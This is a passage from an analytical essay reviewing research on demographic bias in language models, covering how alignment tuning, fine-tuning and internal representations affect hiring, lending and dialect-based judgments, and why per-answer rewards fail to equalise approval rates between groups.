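Wang and colleagues describe these changes as increases of 396%, 413% and 152%. The percentages are so large because the effects in the base models were tiny. Tuning raised the share of contests won by 2.5 points for women and 1.9 for Black candidates, and lowered it by 1.3 for disabled candidates. An earlier version of the paper, with 27 models, found changes in the same direction for each group.

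The boost that tuning gave women did not vary significantly with the share of women in an occupation, but it grew with pay, by about 0.03 in β for each standard deviation in log hourly wages. The average boost was 0.10. In the base models, women had no advantage in the most male-dominated jobs and a slight one in the most female-dominated. The tuned models favoured women in both, and the difference between the two was no longer statistically significant. The results for male-dominated jobs conflict with the Bocconi study, in which women scored lower than men in heavily male occupations. The two studies used different models and résumés, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear.

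### Compared with human employers

For a human benchmark, Wang and colleagues used a meta-analysis by Louis Lippens and others of 169 correspondence experiments from 2005 to 2020.

| Group | Human employers | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Women | +4% | +13% |
| Black candidates | −32% | +8% |
| Disabled candidates | −41% | −6% |

The models' preference for women is larger than the employers', their penalty for disability is much smaller, and their racial preference is in the opposite direction. The sizes are only roughly comparable because employers in the experiments could call back both of two equally good applicants or neither, whereas the models had to choose one. The comparison also depends on the benchmark, since the large US experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters implies a racial penalty of about 9%, not 32%.

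A modest advantage for groups that employers have long disadvantaged could be seen as an over-correction or a welcome correction, depending on how one defines fairness. The disability penalty is harder to defend on either view, because tuning moved the models further in the direction of human discrimination.

### Credentials and missing credentials

Wang and colleagues looked for two patterns that economists associate with statistical discrimination, in which an employer uses beliefs about a group to guess what they don't know about a person.

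The same credential can help some candidates more than others. In the tuned models, each year of work experience raised the log odds of selection by 0.513 for a white man without a disability. The increase was 0.021 larger for women and 0.009 larger for Black candidates, but 0.008 smaller for disabled candidates. Over ten years of experience, these differences add up to 0.21 more for a woman and 0.08 less for a disabled candidate. In the matched pairs, tuning significantly increased the extra benefit of experience for women and Black candidates but not for disabled candidates.

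In Wang and colleagues' figures, the tuned models rewarded general skills more strongly in all three groups than in white men without disabilities, and most strongly in disabled candidates. This is an exception to their conclusion that disabled candidates fare worst across all channels.

The other pattern concerns candidates with no work experience, whose résumés therefore also lacked the job descriptions that conveyed their skills. Among these candidates, the advantage for women fell from 15% to 10%, while the disability penalty rose from 7% to 11%. The advantage for Black candidates fell from 10% to 8%, which could be chance. In the matched pairs, tuning made the loss from missing experience significantly worse for all three groups. Women and Black candidates still came out ahead because they started with an advantage. GPT-4 Turbo's mortgage decisions had a similar pattern, with the largest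 racial gap among weak applications.

### What OLMo 3's training data can explain

To find out why disability fared worst, Wang and colleagues examined OLMo 3's published supervised fine-tuning data, which contains about 2.15 million conversations, 110,295 of them about safety. They used language models to count how many safety conversations mentioned gender, race or disability, how many discussed how people in these groups should be treated, and how many argued for a group's equal standing. They found that disability was underrepresented. The model may have had fewer examples from which to learn that disabled people deserve equal treatment.

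The researchers also looked for the effect inside the models. They took 1,770 pairs in which both candidates were white men without disabilities, changed one label on the first candidate, for example to "disabled", and measured how far this moved the model's internal state towards answering "1" or "2". Of the three labels, disability had the most negative shift between base and tuned models. This shows that the label itself affects the computation but reveals little about the cause, because moving towards "2" is nearly the same as choosing the other candidate.

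The training-data explanation is plausible but is based on only three groups and data from one model family. A direct test would be to add conversations about disability, retrain the model, and see whether the penalty shrinks.

Another study of the same dataset, *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026), gives some reason for caution. The researchers asked OLMo 3 7B to write stories about workers in 15 occupations, using prompts that did not state the worker's gender. The odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. Yet female words outnumbered male ones in the fine-tuning data by only 7.7%, which the researchers consider too little to explain the shift. For most of the 15 occupations, the data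 even mentioned men more often than women.

So simple word counts are a poor guide to what a model learns about gender. Wang and colleagues' counts are more targeted because they separate passing mentions from discussions of how to treat people. A few thousand of those discussions might affect the model more than millions of pronouns. Gadhia and colleagues' first figure also calls for caution because they had to prompt the base model differently, by giving it the opening of a story to continue. The later increases are easier to interpret because the tuned versions all received the same instructions.

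After tuning, the model's output included more women in every kind of job, but the base model's occupational stereotypes remained. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports that stereotypes also persisted in the smaller OLMo 2 1B. Its test measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped of two sentences, with 50% being neutral. The model scored 59.1% after supervised fine-tuning, 59.9% after preference training and 59.4% late in reinforcement learning.

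### Could the base models judge candidates at all?

Small demographic effects in the base models might mean that the models were fair, or that they hardly evaluated the candidates. Wang and colleagues' results mostly support the second explanation. By their estimates, if one candidate had three more years of experience than an otherwise equal rival, the base models would choose that candidate 57% of the time and the tuned models 77%. The regression's pseudo-R², which is about zero when the candidates' characteristics don't help to predict the choice, was −0.003 for the base models and 0.29 for the tuned models.

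Webster (2025) tested eight commercial AI platforms and found that some that appeared unbiased were matching keywords and could not properly assess a résumé. *Fairness Is Not Enough* calls this the "Illusion of Neutrality" and recommends that employers and regulators test competence and bias together.

The same problem affects comparisons over time. Imagine that a model has fixed preferences but adds random noise to each decision. In the regression, each coefficient is then the underlying preference divided by the amount of noise. If tuning did nothing except reduce the noise, every coefficient would grow by the same factor, including those for gender, race and disability. The matched pairs allow a rough check:

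| Characteristic | Base | Tuned | Tuned ÷ base |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more year of education | 0.021 | 0.097 | 4.5 |
| One more year of experience | 0.094 | 0.399 | 4.3 |
| Higher grades (one standard deviation) | 0.142 | 0.496 | 3.5 |
| Technology skills | 0.088 | 0.295 | 3.4 |
| Higher general skills (one standard deviation) | 0.074 | 0.304 | 4.1 |
| Being a woman | 0.026 | 0.126 | 5.0 |
| Being Black | 0.019 | 0.096 | 5.1 |
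| Being disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 2.5 |

After tuning, the weight on qualifications roughly quadrupled, and the advantages for women and Black candidates grew about fivefold. This slightly larger increase may be chance, because the base models' estimate for women is uncertain enough that the true factor could easily be four. The disability penalty grew less than the weight on any qualification. Being disabled hurt a candidate as much as losing 4.4 months of work experience in the base models, but only as much as losing 2.6 months in the tuned models.

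So these results do not establish that tuning taught the models new preferences about gender and race. It may mostly have made them act more consistently on slight preferences they already had. For disability, tuning increased the penalty in actual decisions but reduced it relative to merit. The increase in actual decisions matters to rejected candidates, but the penalty relative to merit matters more to a developer looking for the cause. The developer would change the tuning data to remedy a preference that tuning introduced, but would need to actively correct one from pre-training.

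The noise account is a simplification. Tuning could also have taught the models to read résumés and, separately, to favour women, with effects that are similar in size only by coincidence. Researchers could test this by showing the base models solved hiring cases without demographic details until they weigh qualifications as heavily as the tuned models do, then comparing how the base and tuned models treat each demographic group.

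A stronger experiment would train the same base model twice on OLMo 3's public data, once with the safety conversations and once with them replaced by an equal number of unrelated ones. Both versions would learn to follow instructions and judge candidates. If only the first favoured women or penalised disability more, the safety conversations would be the cause.

### A second comparison, with age

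Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, compared base and tuned versions of ten models, each from a different developer. Their software forced every model to answer with one of the two candidates' names, which reduces the competence problem because a base model could not produce other text. The vacancies covered 76 occupations that mostly require a degree. The researchers signalled race and gender through names, and age through graduation year, comparing applicants under 35 with those over 45.

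The base models did respond to qualifications here. How well a candidate's job titles, degree and skills matched the vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in the base models' choices and 16.5% in the tuned models'. Race, gender and age explained 1.5% before tuning and 1.6% after. On average, tuning improved the models' choices without making demographics much more important.

That average conceals large changes in individual models. The table gives the difference in selection rates, in percentage points, between each group and its comparison group:

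| Model and group | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, Black applicants | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| Granite 4, Black applicants | −6.5 | +1.0 |
| Nemotron Nano 3, women | +3.3 | +9.8 |
| Granite 4, older applicants | 0.0 | −10.0 |

Gemma 3 and Granite 4 are the clearest evidence that tuning can reduce bias in decisions. Both base models put Black applicants at a substantial disadvantage, and tuning nearly eliminated it. (The paper does not label these figures by group, but the context implies that they concern race.) The models also got better at the task, so incompetence can't explain the reduction. But Granite 4 also acquired a severe age penalty, so an auditor who tested only for race would have called its tuning a success.

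Across all ten models, tuning raised selection rates by about 1.5 points for Black applicants and 1.1 for women. These averages are close to what Wang and colleagues found, but depend heavily on a few models. Without Gemma 3 and Granite 4, the change for Black applicants is almost zero. Without Nemotron Nano 3, the change for women falls to 0.5 points but remains statistically significant.

The age result is more consistent. Tuning lowered older applicants' selection rates by 3.6 points on average, and did so in eight of the ten models. Intermediate copies of OLMo 3 suggest that supervised fine-tuning was responsible. That stage also brought the biggest improvement in choosing candidates on their qualifications, so a developer who skipped it to avoid the age bias would lose that improvement. Wang and colleagues did not count conversations about age in the OLMo 3 data, so it is not yet known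 whether the explanation they propose for disability also applies to age.

Tuning also made the models' choices more similar. Bone and colleagues count an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other candidate more than half the time. By this measure, the base models excluded 5.6% of applicants and the tuned models excluded 17.3%. Most of the increase came from similar judgments of qualifications, but with the tuned models the rate was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. An older applicant rejected by one employer's model is therefore less likely to be chosen by another's.

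### Tuning against gender bias alone

Tuning a model against one bias may also change how it treats other groups. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das tested this in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (February 2026). They took three models that already had alignment tuning and applied direct preference optimization using 3,847 gender questions from BBQ, the benchmark for stereotyped guesses. They then tested the models on held-out gender questions and on questions about BBQ's other attributes.

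Overall accuracy rose for every attribute in all three models. When the researchers looked only at ambiguous questions, where the right answer is that there isn't enough information, some results got worse:

| Correct answers to ambiguous questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 89% → 99% | 70% → 89% | 99% → 100% |
| Race or ethnicity | 89% → 95% | 69% → 80% | 95% → 96% |
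| Physical appearance | 89% → 78% | 58% → 43% | 88% → 86% |
| Disability | 77% → 79% | 51% → 47% | 91% → 95% |
| Sexual orientation | 92% → 92% | 73% → 68% | 96% → 94% |

Paraschou and colleagues call this bias spillover. The spillover was often beneficial, as with race. But accuracy on physical appearance fell in every model, and Llama also did significantly worse on disability and sexual orientation. The small declines for Qwen deserve less weight because the paper's significance figures for that model include an impossible probability of 1.611.

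The training data suggest an explanation other than prejudice. Half of the gender questions gave enough information to identify the right person. The researchers turned each question into two pairs, matching the right answer with each wrong one. About a quarter of all pairs therefore trained the models to prefer naming a person to saying "not answerable". The models may have generalized too far from these pairs, since they became more likely to name someone whether or not the facts justified it. On questions about appearance that did have an answer, accuracy rose from 47% to 72% for Mistral and from 68% to 88% for Llama.

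Paraschou and colleagues report only accuracy, not BBQ's bias score, so it's unclear whether the additional guesses followed stereotypes. Their experiment shows that tuning on gender can make a model guess more often about other attributes, but not that the model would reject more disabled applicants.

### Fine-tuning a model that is already tuned

Companies often adapt a tuned model to their own needs, which can undo some of the developer's work. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma on ordinary, harmless conversations, using four low-compute methods that leave the original weights frozen. LoRA and IA³ add a small number of trainable weights inside the model, while Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning train artificial tokens that go in front of the user's text.

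The researchers tested 235 models after discarding those that had broken down. They measured safety by the share of safe responses to 330 harmful requests, and fairness with a shortened version of BBQ. Average safety fell by 2.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Fairness got significantly worse, especially on ambiguous questions, where a quarter of the models lost at least 13 points of accuracy. The declines were largest on questions about sexual orientation and nationality.

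Changes in safety scores predicted changes in fairness poorly. Llama's safety scores hardly changed, yet a quarter of its fine-tuned versions lost 30 points or more on ambiguous questions. Qwen's fairness declined least. Among the fine-tuning methods, IA³ caused no significant decline in fairness, while Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning reduced it most. The researchers then trained 96 more models on programming exercises, which are unrelated to social groups, and again found lower safety and more wrong guesses on ambiguous questions.

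Taraghi and colleagues tested answers to questions, not decisions about applicants, so the effect on approval rates is unknown. Even so, a lender that fine-tunes a model to handle customer emails can't assume that the developer's fairness results still apply. Fine-tuning on the decision itself can instead reduce bias. Li and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on census records and greatly reduced its gap between the sexes.

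## Why do biased associations survive the tuning?

The leading explanation, called the suppression hypothesis, is that tuning suppresses biased statements but leaves many of the associations that the model learned from its pre-training text. The evidence supports a modest version of this hypothesis. Tuned models reject openly stated stereotypes but still follow them in some indirect tasks. Researchers can also find differences between groups in a model's internal calculations even when its decisions are equal. It is much less clear how much the remaining associations affect real applicants, because the most dramatic results come from word lists or from very large artificial changes to a model.

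### What the hypothesis predicts

Explicit bias is prejudice that a model states when asked directly. Implicit bias consists of associations that show only in indirect tasks or decisions. The distinction comes from psychology. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words as fast as they can. Many who support equality are still faster when negative words share a response key with a marginalised group. Researchers who adapt the test to language models look at which words a model pairs rather than how fast it responds.

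Preference training leaves the starting model's tendencies unchanged wherever raters show no preference, which is a reason to expect it to affect the two kinds of bias differently. Raters will nearly always reject a racist insult, but they may never see two answers that differ only in whether Julia or Ben organises the wedding.

If this is what happens, a tuned model should do well on direct questions and worse on indirect ones. Researchers should also be able to find the association inside the model and change the model's answers by manipulating it. Neither result would prove that the association survived from pre-training, because tuning could have created or strengthened it.

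### Pairing words and assigning tasks

In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for implicit bias in eight tuned models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and several versions of Llama 2. GPT-4 had looked almost unbiased on standard tests. For example, it correctly chose "not enough info" for 98% of the ambiguous questions in BBQ. The researchers took 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health from psychological studies and built two tests for each.

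The first is a word-association test. The prompt lists some words and asks the model to write one of two group labels after each. When the labels are "girl" and "boy" and the words are school subjects, the score is

bias = n(girl, arts)/n(girl) + n(boy, science)/n(boy) − 1.

Here n(girl) is the number of subjects the model labels "girl", and n(girl, arts) is how many of those are arts or humanities. The score runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no association. In one reply, GPT-4 gave each label to seven subjects. Five "girl" subjects were arts or humanities and five "boy" subjects were sciences, so the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. When the labels were "white" and "black", GPT-4 put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, which gives the maximum score of 1.

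In the second test, the model makes a decision. In one version, GPT-4 writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a young married couple running two workshops, one on weddings and one on management, and then decides who should lead which. GPT-4 tended to give Julia the wedding workshop and Ben the management one, although it overwhelmingly disagreed with the statement that women are bad at managing people.

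Averaged over the eight models, each test showed significant bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though not the same 19. Race produced the strongest effects. Not every association was hostile; the models favoured gay people in both tests. The decisions were less biased than the word pairings, and the models refused about 20% of the decision prompts but none of the word lists. Safety training evidently taught the models to treat some of these decisions as sensitive, but none of the word lists.

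Bai and colleagues also measured how well GPT-4's word-association scores predict its decisions. Each extra point on the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by 2.68. If GPT-4 would choose evenly with no association, the strongest possible association would raise the share of stereotyped decisions from 50% to about 73%. That link is substantial, but the experiment probably overstates it. GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its own word pairings were part of the text from which it predicted the decision. The researchers also wrote the decisions to match the word lists, which they acknowledge may make the test less realistic.

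The measured bias also depends on whether the model has to compare people. When the researchers described only one person and asked for a yes or no, GPT-4 agreed 91% of the time that a female student should study science, and always agreed that she should study humanities. That gap was much smaller than when it had to divide subjects between a woman and a man. Rozado's hiring tests also found nearly equal ratings but a clear preference in forced choices. The decision test is therefore a better guide to how a model might rank two candidates than to how it would judge Ellen Marsh's loan application by itself.

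The larger models generally had stronger word associations than the smaller ones. Bai and colleagues suggest that tuning may have erased information from small models that large ones retained. A simpler possibility is that small models pair words more erratically, which pulls their scores towards zero whatever they have learned. All eight models had already been tuned, so the study cannot distinguish between these explanations or show where the associations came from.

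### "Black" as a race and as a colour

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. They wrote 9,232 prompts in closely matched pairs. For example, in an explicit prompt they asked the model whether it agreed that "black" is more related to a grenade and "white" to a Walkman. In the matching implicit prompt, they asked it to write "black" or "white" after "grenade" and after "Walkman". In other prompts, they replaced the weapons with words for guilt or with unpleasant adjectives.

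| | Unbiased result | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the stereotype (explicit) | 0% | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Paired "black" with the negative word (implicit) | 50% | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Tuning nearly eliminated the explicit bias but made the implicit bias much worse. Simple suppression would explain the drop in explicit bias but not the rise in implicit bias, which should have stayed at about 64% if tuning had left the association alone.

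Part of the increase may have the same cause as the growing preferences in the hiring experiments, where tuning made models act more consistently on slight leanings. The rise from 64.1% to 91.4% multiplies the log odds by about 4.1, which is close to the increase in the weight that tuned models gave to candidates' qualifications. The models and tasks were different, so the match could be a coincidence. The base model's 49.6% on the explicit prompts looks more like random answering than consistent agreement with half the stereotypes.

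Sun and colleagues also suggest that the bias survives because the tuned model reads "black" and "white" as colours. On this account, the model has learned to be careful when a prompt is about race, but a bare word list does not trigger that caution. They first tested this by changing the wording of the prompt. Telling the model to treat "black" and "white" purely as colours made almost no difference, but replacing the two words with names such as DeShawn and Jake made the bias disappear.

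They then looked inside the smaller, 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates at each layer. The researchers copied the activations for "black" or "white" from a word-association prompt and pasted them into a new prompt in place of a filler word's. The new prompt asked whether that word referred to race or colour. Their score is the resulting rise in the probability of "color" minus the rise for "race", averaged over layers. A positive score means the model represents the word more as a colour.

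| Labels in the association prompt | Stereotyped answers, tuned 70B | Colour score, tuned 8B | Colour score, base 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | 91.4% | 0.188 | −0.022 |
| The same words, described as colours | 93.6% | 0.189 | −0.022 |
| Racially associated names | 38.5% | −0.345 | −0.038 |

In the tuned model, the activations for the plain words behaved almost exactly like those for words that the prompt had described as colours. The base model's activations did not clearly lean either way. So tuning changed how the model represented an ambiguous word, as well as blocking certain outputs.

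A third experiment tested whether reading the words as colours causes the bias. The researchers took the activations for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them while the tuned 8B model was working on the word lists. Stereotyped answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, with the biggest effect when the activations were inserted in early layers. This drop is a little over half of the bias above the 50% mark. Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples that treated the words as racial terms reduced stereotyped answers to 42.4%, but this is weaker evidence because many of the examples also described discrimination and so may have taught the model more than the meaning of the two words.

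These experiments make the colour explanation quite convincing for this task, but they also make it less clear that the 91.4% measures prejudice against people. English has many negative phrases involving the colour black, such as "blackmail" and "black mark", which have little to do with how a model would treat a borrower. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever a reader could plausibly take it as racial. That standard is reasonable for text the public will read. The result with names is more relevant to hiring and lending, though, and in that test the tuned model leaned slightly against the stereotype.

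The split between explicit and implicit bias also varies with model size. The tuned 8B model used in the internal experiments still agreed with 61.1% of the explicit stereotypes, so it is not a clear example of a model that rejects explicit stereotypes but retains implicit bias.

### Judging people by their dialect

The idea that a tuned model is careful only when it recognises a group matters more for signals that occur in real applications, such as dialect. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave models short texts in African American English and standard American English and asked about their writers. In 2,019 pairs, the texts had the same meaning. For example, one text began "I be so happy" and the other "I am so happy". The prompts never mentioned race.

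In tests of 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, the models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the text was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of these speakers and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of standard English.

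Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which was trained with human feedback. They rated the adjectives that each model associated with African Americans on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt named African Americans, the average rose from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. When only the dialect signalled race, the average barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. The researchers argue that developers know about open racism and remove it, whereas common human-feedback datasets have no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. The results fit the suppression hypothesis well, although GPT-3.5 also differed from GPT-3 in ways other than human feedback.

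Those results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models are several generations old and courts do not decide cases from a single tweet. Later studies suggest that the problem persists but is less uniform. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same 2,019 pairs with Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model. Each model rated the texts from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness.

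When the models rated each text separately, they favoured standard English on almost every trait, but most of the differences were small to moderate. The largest differences were in how articulate, incoherent or unsophisticated the text seemed. The difference in articulateness was 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations, while the difference in determination was below 0.2 in every model. The sophistication ratings may partly reflect how the models judge informal writing rather than its author. When the two versions appeared side by side, the gaps generally widened, by 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3.

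Telling the models which dialect each text was in did not reliably reduce their bias. It lowered the bias somewhat in Llama and DeepSeek when they rated texts separately, but raised it in DeepSeek and the GPT-4 model when the texts appeared together. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to the earlier finding that open mentions of race produce more favourable answers, but the two results do not directly conflict, because the earlier prompts named African Americans and the later ones named only a dialect. A model may have learned to speak well of a racial group without connecting the dialect's name to that group.

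Tuning could also make dialect bias worse. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises research showing that quality and toxicity filters disproportionately remove African American English from pre-training text, leaving it in between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major datasets. Reward models also often give lower scores to text in the dialect. A language model tuned on those scores would learn to avoid the dialect, even if no developer intended it.

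### A racial difference behind equal mortgage decisions

Tests with word lists and tweets don't show what happens in a model whose actual decisions look fair. Tripathy and Buckmann studied this case with a mortgage task, mostly using Google's tuned 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model. They created 1,500 pairs of applications. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, and differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or typically white. The model had to answer A to approve or B to deny.

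Gemma approved 27.27% of the applicants with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The name changed the decision in only 22 pairs. Gemma approved only the applicant with the white name in 12 of them and only the applicant with the Black name in the other 10. Its approval rate rose with the credit score, so it did respond to creditworthiness.

The researchers then compared the activations at the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer. For each layer l, they calculated the average difference between the two versions:

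μ_l = average of (h_l with the Black name − h_l with the white name),

where h_l is the list of activations. The length of μ_l grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model builds up a racial signal and cancels it just before answering, which they compare to a fail-safe.

To find out whether this signal can affect decisions, they added it back while the model was processing an application:

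new h_l = h_l + α · μ_l.

For 32 applicants with white names whom Gemma had approved, the researchers added the Black-minus-white difference at a strength set by the number α. Adding it at layers 18 to 24 with α = 40 turned nearly all the approvals into denials. The same procedure did little in the earliest and latest layers. But when the researchers took the difference from layer 46 and inserted it at layer 24, all 32 decisions flipped with α = 10. They argue that the difference in the late layers must therefore contain information relevant to the decision, not just accumulated noise.

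Any change of name alters the activations a little, so the researchers ran a placebo test with pairs of two white names or two Black names. The average differences were much smaller, and adding them flipped far fewer decisions. This is good evidence that the original difference reflects something the Black names share and the white names do not. That could be race, although names can also suggest class and age. The researchers used a tool that breaks activations down into simpler features to look for individual components of the model that represent race, but found none. The information may be spread across many features.

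The effect was also asymmetric. In Gemma, pushing approved white applicants in the "Black" direction caused denials, but pushing approved Black applicants in the "white" direction had little effect. Neither push turned many denials into approvals. In Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, the asymmetry was reversed, and the push had the most effect on applicants with Black names. Qwen was also sensitive to the push in its later layers rather than its middle ones. Like Gemma, it made nearly equal decisions without a push.

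Tripathy and Buckmann take the reversal to mean that each model suppresses racial information in its own way. The reversal also makes the internal difference harder to describe as ordinary prejudice. If both models had absorbed the same hostility towards Black borrowers from similar text, we would expect the "Black" direction to cause denials in both.

### How much do the large pushes prove?

A push can flip decisions just because it is large enough to disrupt the model. At layers 24 and 46 of Gemma, the average racial difference was about 1% of the size of the activations. Multiplying it by 40 adds a change of about 40% of their size, far more than any name produces. Adding the difference once is roughly equivalent to changing the name, and in the matched applications, changing the name hardly affects approvals.

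The later-layer experiment has a similar weakness. Activations are larger in late layers, so the difference from layer 46 is much longer than the one from layer 24, and the same α gives a much stronger push. This could explain some of the later layer's greater success. Length also complicates the placebo test, since the placebo differences were shorter. A stricter test would be to push the activations the same distance in an unrelated direction and check whether the approvals still become denials.

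This danger arose in the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's decisions were also nearly equal, and its internal racial difference grew through the layers too. But in the layers where it was sensitive to the push, the combined probability of the two permitted answers dropped below one half, so the model was no longer answering the question properly. Tripathy and Buckmann could not reliably flip its decisions.

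The racial difference was about 1% of the size of the activations at both layer 24 and layer 46, so it grew roughly in proportion to the activations as a whole. Gemma also rescales its activations before it produces an answer, so some of the sudden drop at the end may come from rescaling rather than removal of racial information.

Pushes in the "white" direction mostly did not make Gemma deny applications, so the disruption caused by any large push does not fully explain the results. The experiments show that the decision can respond to the direction of the racial difference, but not that the model comes close to using that direction on an ordinary application.

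### What changes inside a model during tuning

The mortgage experiment has no usable comparison with the base model because the base version of Gemma approved every application regardless of credit risk. The researchers therefore could not tell whether tuning had hidden an existing link between race and lending. They acknowledge that the separate roles of tuning and pre-training remain unclear.

Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, ran a more direct test on stereotyped text. They further fine-tuned three alignment-tuned models on more than 12,000 examples intended to reduce gender bias. Before and after this, they asked each model to continue neutral sentences such as "My friend is a nurse" and counted how often the continuation described a woman or a man. They also measured how strongly the activations for the same sentences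 pointed in a "female" or "male" direction, calculated from word pairs such as "she" and "he".

Fine-tuning moved Llama 3.1 8B's score for electricians from −0.90 to −0.17, on a scale where −1 means always male and 1 means always female. The professions also moved closer together in the model's activations, but by much less, and they remained further apart than chance would explain. Their order was largely unchanged, so the professions that the original model most often treated as female were still the most female in the fine-tuned model's activations. Fine-tuning therefore changed the output a great deal but only weakened the internal associations.

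The researchers also deleted the gender direction from the activations of the original Llama, and a measure of how far its continuations split the professions by gender fell from 0.44 to 0.08. Deleting a direction is gentler than adding 40 copies of one, so the objection about large pushes applies less here. But the deleted direction represents gender in general, so the model may write fewer words like "she" and "he" without it. That would lower the measure even if the stereotypes had another source.

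Earlier studies found weak or inconsistent links between a model's internal associations and the bias in its output. Bouchouchi and colleagues found a strong link for professions and sports, and they attribute the disagreement to earlier researchers using different prompts to measure the associations and the output bias. If they are right, an internal measure may be informative only about tasks very similar to the one used to measure it.

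Tuning can also strengthen existing biases. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. When a worker's gender was unclear, the models sometimes represented a florist or nurse as female internally but answered "male" when they had to choose. This asymmetry already existed in the base model, and tuning amplified it. In these answers, a default assumption that workers are men replaced the stereotype that florists and nurses are women.

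*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found an even larger change in biases unrelated to social groups. It tested whether hints in a prompt, such as a suggested answer, would sway a model. In four of five model families, the base models changed their answers 0.2% to 4% as often as the tuned ones. The corresponding internal signals were weak before tuning and three to five times stronger afterwards. So a bias inside a tuned model is not necessarily left over from pre-training.

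### Does an unused association matter?

If a model stores a racial difference but makes equal decisions, no applicant is worse off. Removing the information might even do harm. Bai and colleagues point out that a model with no such associations might not be able to recognise a stereotype, and in the Llama 3 experiments, bias increased when the tuned model did not treat a word as racial. Tripathy and Buckmann leave open whether developers should try to eliminate demographic information, since it may have legitimate uses.

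A test of equal decisions covers only the prompts it includes. Bouchouchi and colleagues found that their fine-tuning reduced gender stereotypes in short continuations and language exercises but not in bedtime stories, and that a suitably worded instruction could bring the stereotypes back. Karvonen and Marks produced hiring gaps just by adding realistic details about an employer, without manipulating the model's activations.

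Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that regulators require internal tests as well as tests of decisions. An internal test could show a lender that its model distinguishes between Black and white names, and so lead it to test further. But Gemma, Qwen and Llama all had a growing internal difference and nearly equal approvals, so such a difference is weak evidence about whether a particular bank's applicants will be treated unequally. To find that out, the bank would have to swap the names in its own applications, run them with the full prompt it intends to use, and repeat the test whenever the prompt or the model changes.

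## Why does training on single answers not equalise rates between groups?

Alignment tuning rewards a model for each answer separately, whereas an approval rate depends on many answers. A model can therefore earn a high reward on every loan application and still approve one group much less often than another. Developers also tune a model before they know who will apply. Removing the group label from an application still leaves other details that act as proxies for it. The cut-off between approval and refusal is also fairly arbitrary.

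### Equal rewards, unequal rates

Suppose 100 Greens and 100 Blues apply for a loan. In each group, 20 people have strong files, 50 have weak ones and 30 are borderline. The reward model gives 1 point for approving a strong file or refusing a weak one, and nothing for the opposite. Raters had no preference about the borderline files, so either answer earns half a point. Here are two possible sets of decisions about the Greens:

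| Greens' files | Approved in set 1 | Approved in set 2 | Reward per answer, both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 strong | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| 30 borderline | 20 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 50 weak | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 40 | 25 | 85 points in all |

Every answer earns the same reward in both sets, yet the model approves 40% of Greens in one and 25% in the other. If it approves 40% of Blues in both, the statistical parity difference is zero in set 1 and −0.15 in set 2. Training that maximises the reward therefore does not favour either set. When rewards are tied, tuning preserves the model's existing tendencies, so a model that refused five out of six borderline Greens before tuning would still do so afterwards.

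Assuming exact ties is a simplification, but the reward for a one-letter loan decision probably contains little useful information, because most raters compare conversational answers and few know which borrowers repay.

Rewarding the model for each Green applicant it approves would not reliably fix this, because one more approval narrows the gap only if Greens have the lower approval rate, and widens it otherwise. The right reward therefore depends on all the other decisions, and a reward that equalises rates among one lender's applicants may create a gap among another's. Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, addressed this by training on batches of people and penalising the difference between men's and women's predicted rates within each batch.

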